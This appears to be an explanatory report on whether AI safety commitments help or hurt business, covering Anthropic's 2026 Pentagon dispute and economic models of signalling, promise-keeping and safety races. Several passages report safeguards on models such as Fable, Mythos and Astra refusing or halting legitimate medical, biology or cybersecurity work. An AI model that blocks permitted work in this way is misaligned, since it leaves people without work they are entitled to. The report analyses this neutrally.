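# Whether a commitment to AI safety limits helps or hurts a company's business, and how that depends on the customer

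## What counts as a safety commitment, and who the customers are

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company to limit how customers use its models, how the models behave, or when the company builds and releases them. Companies make the same promises to everyone, but their customers want different things. Most of the evidence on whether these promises help or hurt sales is from 2026 and concerns one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

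On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The next day, Claude overtook OpenAI's ChatGPT to reach first place in US app downloads. The news site Axios reported both events in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* and called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. The same refusal lost Anthropic one customer and made it popular with many others, so the explanation has to lie partly in who these customers were and what each could do in response.

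### Four kinds of commitment

"Commitment to safety" covers at least four different things, which reach customers by different routes.

A use restriction is a contract or policy term that forbids customers certain uses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about such terms. According to the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, excluded Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax contractual prohibitions. A company loses no business from customers who never wanted to do what a restriction forbids, which probably describes most customers. But it can lose the whole account of a customer who does want to, or who objects to a supplier having any say. Losses should therefore be few but large, and any gain has to come from other buyers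 who hear about the restriction and approve of it.

Safeguards are technical measures that make a model refuse, block or reroute certain requests. They can affect any user, even one with an ordinary purpose. After Anthropic released its Fable and Mythos models, customers complained about how often the models refused. In September 2026 the company released updated versions. It said their safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That same week, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. These interruptions cause a small loss to each of a great many customers. The benefit is harder for buyers to see because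 prevented attacks go unnoticed.

Promises about development and release bind the company itself. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it in February 2026. The policy sets capability thresholds, for example on the production of chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic commits to adding security and deployment safeguards when a model reaches one. Customers don't sign the policy, but they may notice that a model arrives late or lacks some of its abilities, which matters a good deal if buyers go wherever the best model is. Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence. It also conceded in its stock-market prospectus that capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

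Public advocacy for regulation changes neither the product nor the contract, but it can affect sales through politics and through what people think of the product. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) recounts that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 and later endorsed SB 53, a weaker one that took effect in 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) argues that airlines found it worse to voice a fear about themselves than to say nothing.

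Advocacy could also help a company's business through regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit one's own firm, usually at the expense of competitors. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (2025). If Sacks is right, advocacy could raise Anthropic's sales even if no customer cared about safety, and that gain would not be a reward from buyers.

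The four kinds overlap in practice. A company can forbid work on biological weapons in its usage policy, train the model to refuse it, and delay a release until the refusals are reliable. Still, evidence about one kind does not carry over easily to another. The Pentagon's reaction to a contract clause is poor evidence of how a hospital will react to refused biology questions. Making any of these commitments also does not settle whether a company is safe. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (November 2026), a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety attacked what it saw as a gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI. Sales depend on what buyers believe about the promise, and buyers can trust it too much or too little.

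### Customer environments

A customer environment is a kind of buyer and the rules it buys under. Five features seem to most affect how a buyer responds to a commitment. The entries below are rough, and large organizations differ from one another.

| Customer | Who chooses | Who pays | Who bears the harm if the AI fails or someone abuses it | How easily the buyer can switch | Other ways to punish the seller |
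| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military | Defense officials | Taxpayers | Troops, civilians in war zones, people under surveillance | Slowly, over months | Exclusion from defense supply chains, public attacks by officials |
| Civilian government | Agency officials, whom the president can overrule | Taxpayers | Members of the public who depend on the agency | Depends on the system; an order from above can force it | Government-wide orders, regulation |
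| Business | Managers and technical staff | The firm | The firm, its clients and its staff | Fairly quickly | Demands for better terms, lawsuits |
| Consumer | The user | The user, or nobody on a free plan | Mostly the user | In minutes | Bad reviews, boycott campaigns |

The people who choose a model for the military do not pay for it themselves, and others bear most of the harm when it fails. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, argued that chatbots make too many errors for use in weapons and would kill noncombatants and the military's own troops. She was speaking to the Associated Press, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar reason for the company's limits, saying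 that frontier systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

Switching suppliers is slow at the Pentagon too. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic was the only company among its peers with approval for classified military systems. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

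A supplier this hard to replace would normally be in a strong bargaining position, but a government can do more than stop buying. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts its use in defense work. That put Anthropic's partnerships with other military contractors in doubt, although the contractors had not started the dispute. This is a spillover, where conduct toward one group of customers changes sales to another. Trump's order to stop using Claude caused another spillover because it covered all civilian agencies, though the dispute concerned military use.

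A business buyer chooses the product, pays for it, and bears much of the harm, so it has reason to care about both safety and convenience. It can also leave fairly easily. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) highlights that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing while its customers can cut their usage relatively quickly. Even a modest fall in usage could therefore hurt the company.

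Businesses can also bargain over the commitment itself. Anthropic at first required that it store customer data to watch for misuse of its strongest models, but many firms wanted it to keep none. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes how the company then worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Counting only cancelled accounts would miss how customers' objections changed the form of the safeguard, and would understate how much the original data rule hurt Anthropic's business.

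Consumers switch most easily of all. An app takes minutes to install, and Anthropic lets customers export their data and the model's memory of them in portable formats. Consumers can also make trouble for a company they do not buy from. On the Saturday after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, the number of one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded two days later that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". These consumers disapproved of what OpenAI had agreed to do for someone else, not of any change to ChatGPT. Downloading a free app is an easy way to express that disapproval, and it is only weak evidence that the same people would pay more or stay longer.

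### When a commitment is an asset and when it is a liability

A commitment is an asset if the company does better with it than the same company would have done, over the same period, without it. It is a liability if the company does worse. Five quantities can show the difference:

- revenue from each group of customers;
- price, meaning what a customer pays for comparable use;
- retention, the share of new customers still active after a stated time;
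- cost of sale, which includes the staff time and concessions it takes to close a contract;
- legal exposure, the expected cost of lawsuits, penalties and contractual liability.

Price and retention feed into revenue, so adding all five together would count some effects twice. They are still worth tracking separately because they can move before total revenue does. For the sum, let ΔR be the change in revenue that the commitment causes in one customer group, ΔC the change in cost of sale and ΔL the change in legal exposure. The value of the commitment is then

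V = Σ (ΔR − ΔC − ΔL),

where the sum runs over all customer groups. V can be positive overall while the term for one group, such as the military, is heavily negative. It leaves out the engineering cost of building the safeguards, which a company would have to subtract before deciding whether the commitment was worth making.

A small rise in selling costs can make a safety commitment hurt a business even when it raises revenue, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a commitment drives away 2% of business customers, and the rest accept a price 3% higher. Revenue rises by about 0.9%, since 0.98 × 1.03 ≈ 1.009. Now suppose nervous buyers also want longer negotiations, which raises selling costs from 10% to 12% of revenue. For every 100 of original revenue, the amount left after selling costs falls from 90 to about 88.8.

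Anthropic warned investors that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Delayed purchases reduce revenue for a time, while extra protections increase selling costs and legal exposure. Risk factors in a prospectus deserve some caution, though, because companies write them partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and they describe possible effects rather than ones that have occurred.

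Safeguards can also reduce legal exposure. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said that failures by AI agents can hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or damaged trust among business customers. A safeguard that prevents such a failure saves money, but the saving doesn't appear in sales reports, and complaints about refusals are much easier to count. Counting only the visible effects therefore tends to make safeguards look worse than they are.

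It is hard to know how a company would have done without its safety commitment. Claude was already spreading quickly among businesses after several product launches when the Pentagon dispute broke out, so growth afterward does not by itself show that the refusal helped. Some of the new Claude users were presumably reacting to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, which came within hours of Anthropic's loss. If OpenAI had also refused, the two companies would have looked much more alike. The fact that Anthropic keeps a commitment is also weak evidence that the commitment helps its business. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it may keep a promise that loses money.

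### Three answers, and who gives them

Anthropic's leaders say that customers reward safety. WIRED quoted Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as saying at a WIRED event in December 2025, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, a Fortune feature by Kahn, credited the company's safety focus with helping it win business from large companies. If this is right, buyers choosing between models of similar quality should favor the supplier with stronger commitments. Daniela Amodei's remark does not fully support that conclusion, because a buyer can want a safe product and still be unwilling to accept the refusals, delays or data rules that come with it.

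Dario Amodei, by contrast, has emphasized the costs. In a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he listed strong biological safeguards, support for SB 53, the delay of Mythos and the clash with the Department of War as commercially costly to the company. The two positions are compatible if the reputation Anthropic earns from the whole set outweighs the cost of each item. But both speakers had reason to emphasize what suited their audience, whether the rewards for the business world or the sacrifices for critics who doubt the company's sincerity. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the advantage lies inside the company, because its belief in its own commitment gives it license to favor its business aggressively and even to challenge the government.

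Pentagon officials hold that limits make a supplier unreliable. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a commentary sympathetic to Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, summarizes his central point as being that the military need not rely on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is an argument about control. Someone could accept that Claude is an excellent model and that Anthropic's limits are sensible, and still not want a private company to have a veto in the middle of an operation. The argument applies most directly to use restrictions, but a business that builds on a model has a milder version of the same worry, since a safeguard that halts a legitimate task at the wrong moment also makes the supplier unreliable.

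Some market analysts think product quality outweighs both effects. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose 45% over three months to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mostly to products, because customers disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. On this view, sales should follow model releases and hardly change when a company makes or drops a safety commitment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, observed in July that Anthropic stood alone in nearly every AI policy dispute and was still the world's most valuable startup. Product quality would explain this, but so would customers liking a company that stands alone.

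However, Mowshowitz also lists as a cause the data-retention terms on Fable, which existed so that Anthropic could detect misuse. Most accounts would describe a buyer who left over those terms as unhappy with the product, though the buyer left because of a safeguard. Product quality is hard to separate from a safety commitment when the commitment is part of what the customer uses every day.

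## What economic theory predicts

Whether a feature helps a product sell depends first on whether buyers agree about it. Economists call differentiation vertical when every buyer would prefer more of the feature at the same price, as with battery life in a phone, and horizontal when buyers disagree, as with how spicy a sauce should be. A vertical advantage lets a company charge everyone a little more, or win customers at the same price. A horizontal difference attracts some customers and repels others, so its value depends on how many customers are in each group, how much they spend and how strongly they feel.

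Daniela Amodei's remark that nobody asks for a less safe product treats safety as vertical, meaning that all buyers prefer more of it. That is surely right for everyday reliability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that offers unqualified legal advice to a customer asking about cancellation terms, which no travel agency wants from its chatbot. But buyers do disagree about use restrictions. A ban on mass domestic surveillance appeals to someone who fears surveillance, is a drawback for an agency that wants the option, and doesn't matter to a firm that uses Claude to write software. Safeguards can even divide opinion within a single customer. A filter on virology questions may reassure a university's lawyers but get in the way of its virologists.

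A horizontal difference can be profitable even if most buyers dislike it. Two suppliers with interchangeable models have to undercut each other until neither earns much. Suppose one of them adopts a restriction that 40% of buyers like and the rest dislike. Both suppliers may then be able to raise prices a little, because fewer customers will switch for a small discount. This only works while the rival doesn't adopt the same restriction, so the value of a restriction depends partly on what competitors do.

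Even when all buyers want more safety, the AI company may not earn much from providing it. Tsoy models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. They generally spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the value of its safety work. In an invented example, if safety work costing $50 million saved customers $100 million, and the provider could collect only 40% of that saving in fees, it would lose $10 million. Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI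 system less useful, which leaves out the refusals that customers complain about.

### Safety that buyers cannot check

AI safety is largely a credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A repair to a part of the car that the owner never sees is another example. By contrast, shoppers can judge a shirt before they pay for it and a restaurant meal once they have eaten it. Users of an AI model soon find out if it invents citations, but they can use it for years without learning whether it would help a stranger plan an attack.

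Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare this with aviation software, whose safety customers also cannot evaluate directly. Counting failures after release is a poor way for buyers to judge safety when a failure may be irreversible. They, all working at OpenAI at the time, add that developers may not know how safe their own systems are, because neural networks are hard to interpret. An overconfident company could therefore spend too little on safety without deceiving anyone.

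Buyers who cannot measure safety have to rely on assurance. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic's safety-first positioning assures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. Published test results can provide some of that assurance. A summary of *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* likens the company's reports on model limits and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safeguards, to crash-test results. The comparison is only partly apt, because car buyers can rely on an outside body to put every car through the same collision, whereas a company reporting on its own model chooses what to test and publish.

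Another way to reassure buyers is to do something costly. Economists call an action a signal if it reveals something that buyers cannot observe directly, such as whether a company means its promise. The cost alone does not make a signal believable. The action must cost more to a company that does not mean the promise. If B is the value to a company of having buyers believe it, the signal works when

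cost to a sincere company < B < cost to an insincere company.

Only the sincere company then gains by sending it. Publishing a statement of principles fails this test because it costs both companies almost nothing.

Giving up a contract, as Anthropic did, is much more expensive, but it may not pass the test either. Sincere and insincere companies lose the same revenue by refusing, so any difference in the net cost has to come from what each would have lost by accepting. Suppose, with invented figures, that the contract is worth $200 million. A sincere company might lose $150 million by accepting, because staff who joined for the promise would leave, so refusing costs it a net $50 million. An insincere company has no such staff and gives up the full $200 million. If a reputation for sincerity is worth $100 million, only the sincere company refuses. If it is worth $300 million, both refuse,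 and buyers learn nothing about which company is sincere. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity when the public rewards refusals more generously.

Claude rose in the app rankings after Anthropic had refused, and a cynical company could hardly have counted on that rise. This makes the refusal more believable than a similar one would be now that other companies have seen the response. Still, the refusal is mainly evidence that Anthropic will turn down money over surveillance and weapons, and is weak evidence about how well Claude's safeguards work.

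### When a promise is worth keeping

Buyers also need to know whether a company will keep its promise once breaking it becomes profitable. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies promises that no court enforces. In its model, a firm promises high quality but can secretly supply low quality. If it does, its customers find out after the purchase, every other buyer hears of it, and the firm never again sells at the high-quality price.

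Klein and Leffler concluded that the threat of losing future sales keeps a firm honest only if the price stays far enough above cost that the future earnings at stake exceed the one-time gain from cheating. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, the firm earns nothing extra on future sales, so it has nothing to lose by cheating.

In a simple form that allows for imperfect detection, a company keeps its promise when

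q × m / r > g.

Here m is the premium the promise earns each year, r is the discount rate (how much less the company values money received a year later), q is the chance that buyers notice a breach and punish it, and g is the one-time gain from breaking the promise. m/r is the present value of receiving m every year forever.

Suppose the premium is $1 billion a year and the discount rate is 10%. The future premiums are then worth $10 billion today. If there is a 30% chance that buyers will detect and punish a breach, the company expects to lose $3 billion by breaking its promise, so it will break it for any gain above $3 billion. If buyers were certain to detect and punish a breach, the company would break its promise only for a gain above $10 billion.

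Klein and Leffler's main model in effect assumes that cheating is always detected (q = 1). They acknowledge that the premium must be higher if buyers communicate imperfectly or forget, or if new and uninformed buyers keep arriving. AI safety is probably an even harder case, because buyers in the model can recognize poor quality once they have the product. The chance of detection also varies a lot between promises. For example, outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but they cannot easily see what the model does on a classified military network.

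The premium m is easy to overestimate, since it includes only what the company earns because of the promise. That could be very little if customers come for the quality of the model, and a price war would reduce it further. A company that is short of cash or afraid of falling behind cares more about the near future, so its discount rate is higher. At a rate of 30%, the $3 billion threshold in the example drops to $1 billion. When buyers disagree about a promise, those who dislike it will pay the company to break it. For example, if the promise restricts military use, g includes the military contract.

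Klein and Leffler also regard heavy advertising as a sign that a firm will probably keep its promises. The expense makes sense only if the firm expects years of premium sales to repay it, and cheating would forfeit those sales. Giving up a contract might be a similar sign. If so, buyers could trust the company without judging its character, as long as they believed it had future earnings to protect.

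The theory assumes that managers care only about wealth, not about honesty for its own sake. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic may keep promises that fail the condition, so the condition is better read as showing how far buyers can rely on self-interest alone.

### How one customer's reaction spreads to others

Theory predicts the likely direction of each customer group's response to a use restriction, but the total effect on revenue depends on each group's share of it. Suppose a company gets 1% of its revenue from the military, 15% from consumers and 84% from businesses. It refuses a military demand and loses all its military revenue, while consumers spend 10% more and businesses barely react.

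| Customer group | Share of revenue | Change in spending | Effect on total revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military | 1% | −100% | −1.00% |
| Consumer | 15% | +10% | +1.50% |
| Business, if slightly pleased | 84% | +1% | +0.84% |
| Business, if slightly put off | 84% | −1% | −0.84% |

Total revenue rises by 1.34% if businesses are slightly pleased and falls by 0.34% if they are slightly put off. The large reactions from other customers nearly cancel out, so the small reaction from businesses decides whether revenue rises or falls. A drop of only about 0.6% in business spending would wipe out the small gain that remains. At a company growing as fast as Anthropic, a drop that small would be very hard to detect.

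The result also depends on each customer group's share of revenue. If the military provided 5% of revenue and businesses 80%, the same reactions would reduce total revenue by 2.7% to 4.3%. A supplier that depends heavily on defense work would lose money by refusing even if every other customer approved.

### Harms to people who are not customers

So far, buyers have cared about safety mainly for their own sake, but many of the harms from AI fall on other people. Askell and colleagues point to algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Courts buy these tools, but defendants suffer from their errors. Ordinary products can also harm people who didn't buy them. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as buyers.

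Economists call harms to people outside a transaction negative externalities. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing them, because the victims are not customers who could stop buying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a typical market failure, in which the cost of developing a product does not include its full cost to society. Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of this harm, but Askell and colleagues note that it may be hard to hold any one company liable for a diffuse harm such as a loss of trust in online information.

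Liability also has an upper limit, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Imagine a company worth $20 billion whose model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is $200 million. A $500 million safeguard that removes the risk would be worth its cost to society but not to the company.

Companies should therefore expect to earn the least from commitments that mostly protect the public, such as safeguards against biological weapons, and the most from those that protect the buyer. But some buyers care about strangers, as the one-star reviews of ChatGPT after OpenAI's Pentagon deal suggest, and a large enough disaster would hurt customers too.

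Competition can make the problem worse. Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies may face a collective action problem, in which all of them would prefer that everyone be careful but each gains by cutting corners. Suppose two companies earn 8 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 2 and the other earns 10. Each company earns 2 more by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both are careless and earn 4 instead of 8.

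Dario Amodei made the same comparison to the prisoner's dilemma when explaining why Anthropic did not release Claude in 2022. A TIME profile, excerpted in the blog post *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), reports that he sees the market as rewarding companies that take risks and punishing responsible ones.

Customers could in principle solve this problem without any agreement between companies. If they spent 3 less with any careless company, a careless company would earn 7 against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one. A careful company would earn 1 more in either case. But customers would have to know which company was careless, which is hard to learn about a credence good.

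Askell and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to this pessimism. Careful development hurts a company more if being first brings a large advantage, and they concede that AI may offer no such advantage. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research, know more about the market and face clearer regulation. Business customers' freedom to switch also makes an early lead less valuable. However, it also means a company loses more by being behind at any moment, and the pessimistic argument applies to a perpetual race to stay ahead as well as to a race with a finish line.

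### Races in which safety is a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case, where the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity e, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind a rival's success, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

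In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so each wins with probability 1/n. By cutting safety a tiny amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

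s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

When the importance of capability relative to safety (μ) and the enmity between teams (e) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. Surprisingly, if both teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival feels pressure to cut safety. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot.

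This model has no customers, and safety's only effect on a team is to slow it down. It is the purest version of the view that a safety commitment loses business. In business, the equivalent is a company that delays a release for extra testing and loses market share to a less cautious competitor, a risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the model is also static, so teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. In their own model, two firms watch each other and either can stop permanently. When the risk of disaster is high enough relative to the profit from continuing, each firm prefers to stop if its rival does too. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei both indicated that they would favor a pause if all their competitors paused. Amodei added that an enforceable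 agreement would be very hard to reach.

In this model, the race ends at or before a definite point if each firm can immediately detect that the other has stopped. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster strikes. Trust also matters, because a firm that thinks its rival will never stop has little reason to stop first. Faster detection does not always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

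A second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Between racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can persist at levels in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities until they release a product, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

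Information mostly helps in these models but does harm in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose only once and can respond to news of a close rival only by cutting their own safety. Firms that meet repeatedly can reward a rival's restraint by holding back too. Repeated competition seems closer to the real industry, in which companies release new AI models every few months. The firms in the repeated models slow down to protect their own profits from disaster, and no customer pays them for it. A real company could therefore keep a safety commitment out of self-interest even if the commitment brought in no sales.

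### The race to the top

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes the opposite hope, that the company can start a "race to the top" in which developers must compete to build the safest and most secure systems. It asserts that "the market agrees" with Anthropic's emphasis on safety. *Two Anthropics* explains the reasoning. Less careful companies will set the standard at the frontier unless a company that cares about safety competes there. By competing, that company can also hire strong researchers and publish its practices, which rivals will copy if they see them working.

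The model by Armstrong and colleagues can be adapted to show how strongly buyers would have to prefer safety to change the outcome of a race. Suppose their preference restores half of the score a team loses by adding safety, so that each unit of safety lowers the score by half a unit instead of a full one. The risk then falls from 50% to zero with two teams, but only from 80% to 60% with five. Buyers' preferences therefore have to be stronger in a crowded market.

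A company that starts a successful race to the top no longer stands out once its rivals have copied its commitment. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. If a premium of $1 billion a year lasted only 17 months, it would bring in about $1.4 billion, far less than the $10 billion that a permanent premium is worth at a 10% discount rate. After that, the company would need the commitment to stay in the market but would earn nothing extra from it. Breaking it could still drive customers away.

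*Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition improves some kinds of safety, because customers get upset when models are unreliable and companies hurry to fix the problem. But it argues that this pressure does not ensure that every developer is safe enough. A race to the top could raise average safety without making the most careless company any safer. Companies can also weaken their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to outside reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier pledges to pause.

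Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares a safety limit adopted by one company with one adopted by all. In the model, three companies racing without a limit go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three adopt the same limit on computing power for research, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. If only one adopts it, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. The inputs are illustrative, and many come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The companies' payoffs also exclude sales to customers, so the model can't be used to predict whether buyers would reward a company that slowed down.

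Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, concludes that companies should have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He told Axios that the AI race might then not have escalated (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). A law that bound every developer would protect a careful company from losing sales to careless rivals. It would also remove much of the company's advantage from being more careful, so a company that profits from its reputation for safety has commercial reasons both to support and to oppose such a law.

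## What happened with government and military buyers

American defense and intelligence agencies used Claude for about two years under terms that included Anthropic's restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon decided to stop accepting those restrictions. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts and ruled mostly for Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit later ruled against the company in a parallel case, so her conclusions are less settled than the facts she set out.

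### From contract to ultimatum

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

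Claude Gov came with fewer restrictions than the commercial product. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These prohibitions had been in force all along, but the Pentagon did not identify any supply-chain risk from Anthropic until March 2026.

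In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept an all-lawful-purposes term, which would let it use Claude for anything the law permits, regardless of Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept its two restrictions on weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the weapons uses, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain scattered records about millions of people and have a model combine them into a profile of each person, which a promise to obey the law might not prevent.

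On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's restrictions now conflicted with a department-wide rule, which left negotiators little room to compromise. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term.

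Hegseth threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national security requires. The threats are hard to reconcile, since it would be odd to force a company to supply a product that was too dangerous to use.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his statement barred these companies from using Claude even for work unrelated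 to the military.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon and written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Judge Lin took the email as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Trump's order. It accepted the all-lawful-purposes term but also stated limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It tied these limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy, and said its own technical safeguards would help enforce them. After criticism, OpenAI amended the agreement within days to state more explicitly that the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

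OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits covered much the same subjects but differed in who could decide what was allowed. If Congress legalized a new kind of surveillance, the Pentagon could go ahead under a limit that follows the law, but would still need Anthropic's agreement under Anthropic's limit. OpenAI's amendment narrowed this difference, although a ban on intentional surveillance still allows disputes over what an agency intended.

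In a staff memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival that had just signed with the customer he was losing, so this is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's limits work. But the agreement suggests that the Pentagon could accept a contract that mentioned surveillance and weapons. It objected mainly to limits that went beyond the law and that a supplier could enforce. A safety commitment can probably survive in a military contract if the buyer gets to interpret it, but it is then less useful to anyone who wanted an outside check on the buyer.

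### Two laws and two courts

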